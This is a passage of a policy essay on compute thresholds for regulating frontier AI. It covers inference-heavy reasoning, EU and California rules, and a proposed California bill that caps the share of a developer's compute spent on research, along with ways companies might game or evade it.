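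One reply is that the extra inference costs money on every answer. Suppose the model has 10^11 parameters and an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, which takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times as much reasoning, an answer takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Serving 100 million such answers a day would need about 2.3 million H100s running at top speed. After about 500 million answers, the developer would have used as much compute as training the 10^27 FLOP model takes, and that model could give each answer at a far lower cost. Any company that wants to sell this level of performance to a mass market has good reason to train the larger model, and will cross the threshold when it does.

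Ord accepts much of this. If reasoning takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a model, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. That would reduce their effect on the economy and give governments some time to react.

The reply is much weaker for someone who needs only a few answers, such as a criminal seeking help with a biological weapon, than for a company serving 100 million customers. A thousand of the long answers above would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over three weeks at top speed. Ten H100s running at a tenth of that speed would take the same time. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many sites, so watching the largest data centres would not reveal it. The main protection for society is that the gains tend to level off, and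 companies are working to overcome that.

Ord doesn't conclude that lawmakers should abandon compute thresholds. Models with large training runs also benefit from long reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models given extra training to use long reasoning. The lower threshold would complicate a rule whose main attraction is its simplicity. It would also soon apply to most serious models, since nearly all leading developers now train their models to reason.

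His other suggestion is to test capabilities with a large inference budget. The European code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference into account, and the Commission could respond to the results by designating smaller models. SB 53 provides no such power, so in California a small model that reasons for a very long time remains outside the definition regardless of its capabilities.

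Developers can also use long reasoning during training. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing games with search and then training its network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and after 40 days and 29 million games the program was far better than any human player. Ord thinks language models might improve in a similar way, though he is unsure whether this will work. The European count would include this computation, because the model's own outputs become its training data. But Ord points out that the European duties depend on a model reaching the market, so a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing.

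### Counting a company's computation

SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would avoid many of these problems by measuring how a company uses all its compute. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From April 2027, a very large developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.

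Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes monthly reports that a company would publish to show how it divides its compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues explain that "research" here includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

This is a better measure of how much effort a company puts into making AI more capable. Nobody has to decide which model an experiment belongs to, or whether to count a larger model's compute toward a smaller one. Failed runs count as much as successful ones. Suppose the developer in the invented example did everything in the table, and nothing else, within one year. Research would then account for 1.64 × 10^26 of the 1.84 × 10^26 FLOP, or 89%, though the finished model's official European total was only 1.4 × 10^25.

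But capping research's share of compute doesn't cap the amount. With a cap of 50%, the company could comply by cutting research to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or by using eight times as much compute to serve its customers, without cutting research. If its total compute tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending does, its research compute could triple too. The cap would also be hardest on a developer with few customers, which has little other use for its chips. Mowshowitz supports the bill but reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who likes other parts of it, has doubts about limiting a fraction of compute. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of progress, which might address some of these problems.

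Developers can also manipulate the research share, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. If it switches the customer chips to a number format that is twice as fast, the reported research share falls from 50% to 33%, even though half the chips still do research. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room for such choices.

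Lifland and colleagues worry most that the bill still relies on a threshold for individual models. The cap covers only work on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company might do its research with smaller models instead. It could even escape the bill's $1 billion spending test, which counts only research involving the larger models. Algorithmic progress makes this easier each year, and they want legislators to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models. The bill might also let a frontier developer outsource research to start-ups, whose compute would not count towards the developer's cap.

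A company-wide total gives no warning about a particular model and, like other company-based rules, does not cover small groups that use someone else's weights. It is also harder to check than the size of one training run, because an inspector has to know what every group of chips was doing, and the same work can serve two purposes. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow instructions, for example, could count as reducing risk or as research. The bill would not require independent verification of the reports, or let the regulator audit them, until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins.
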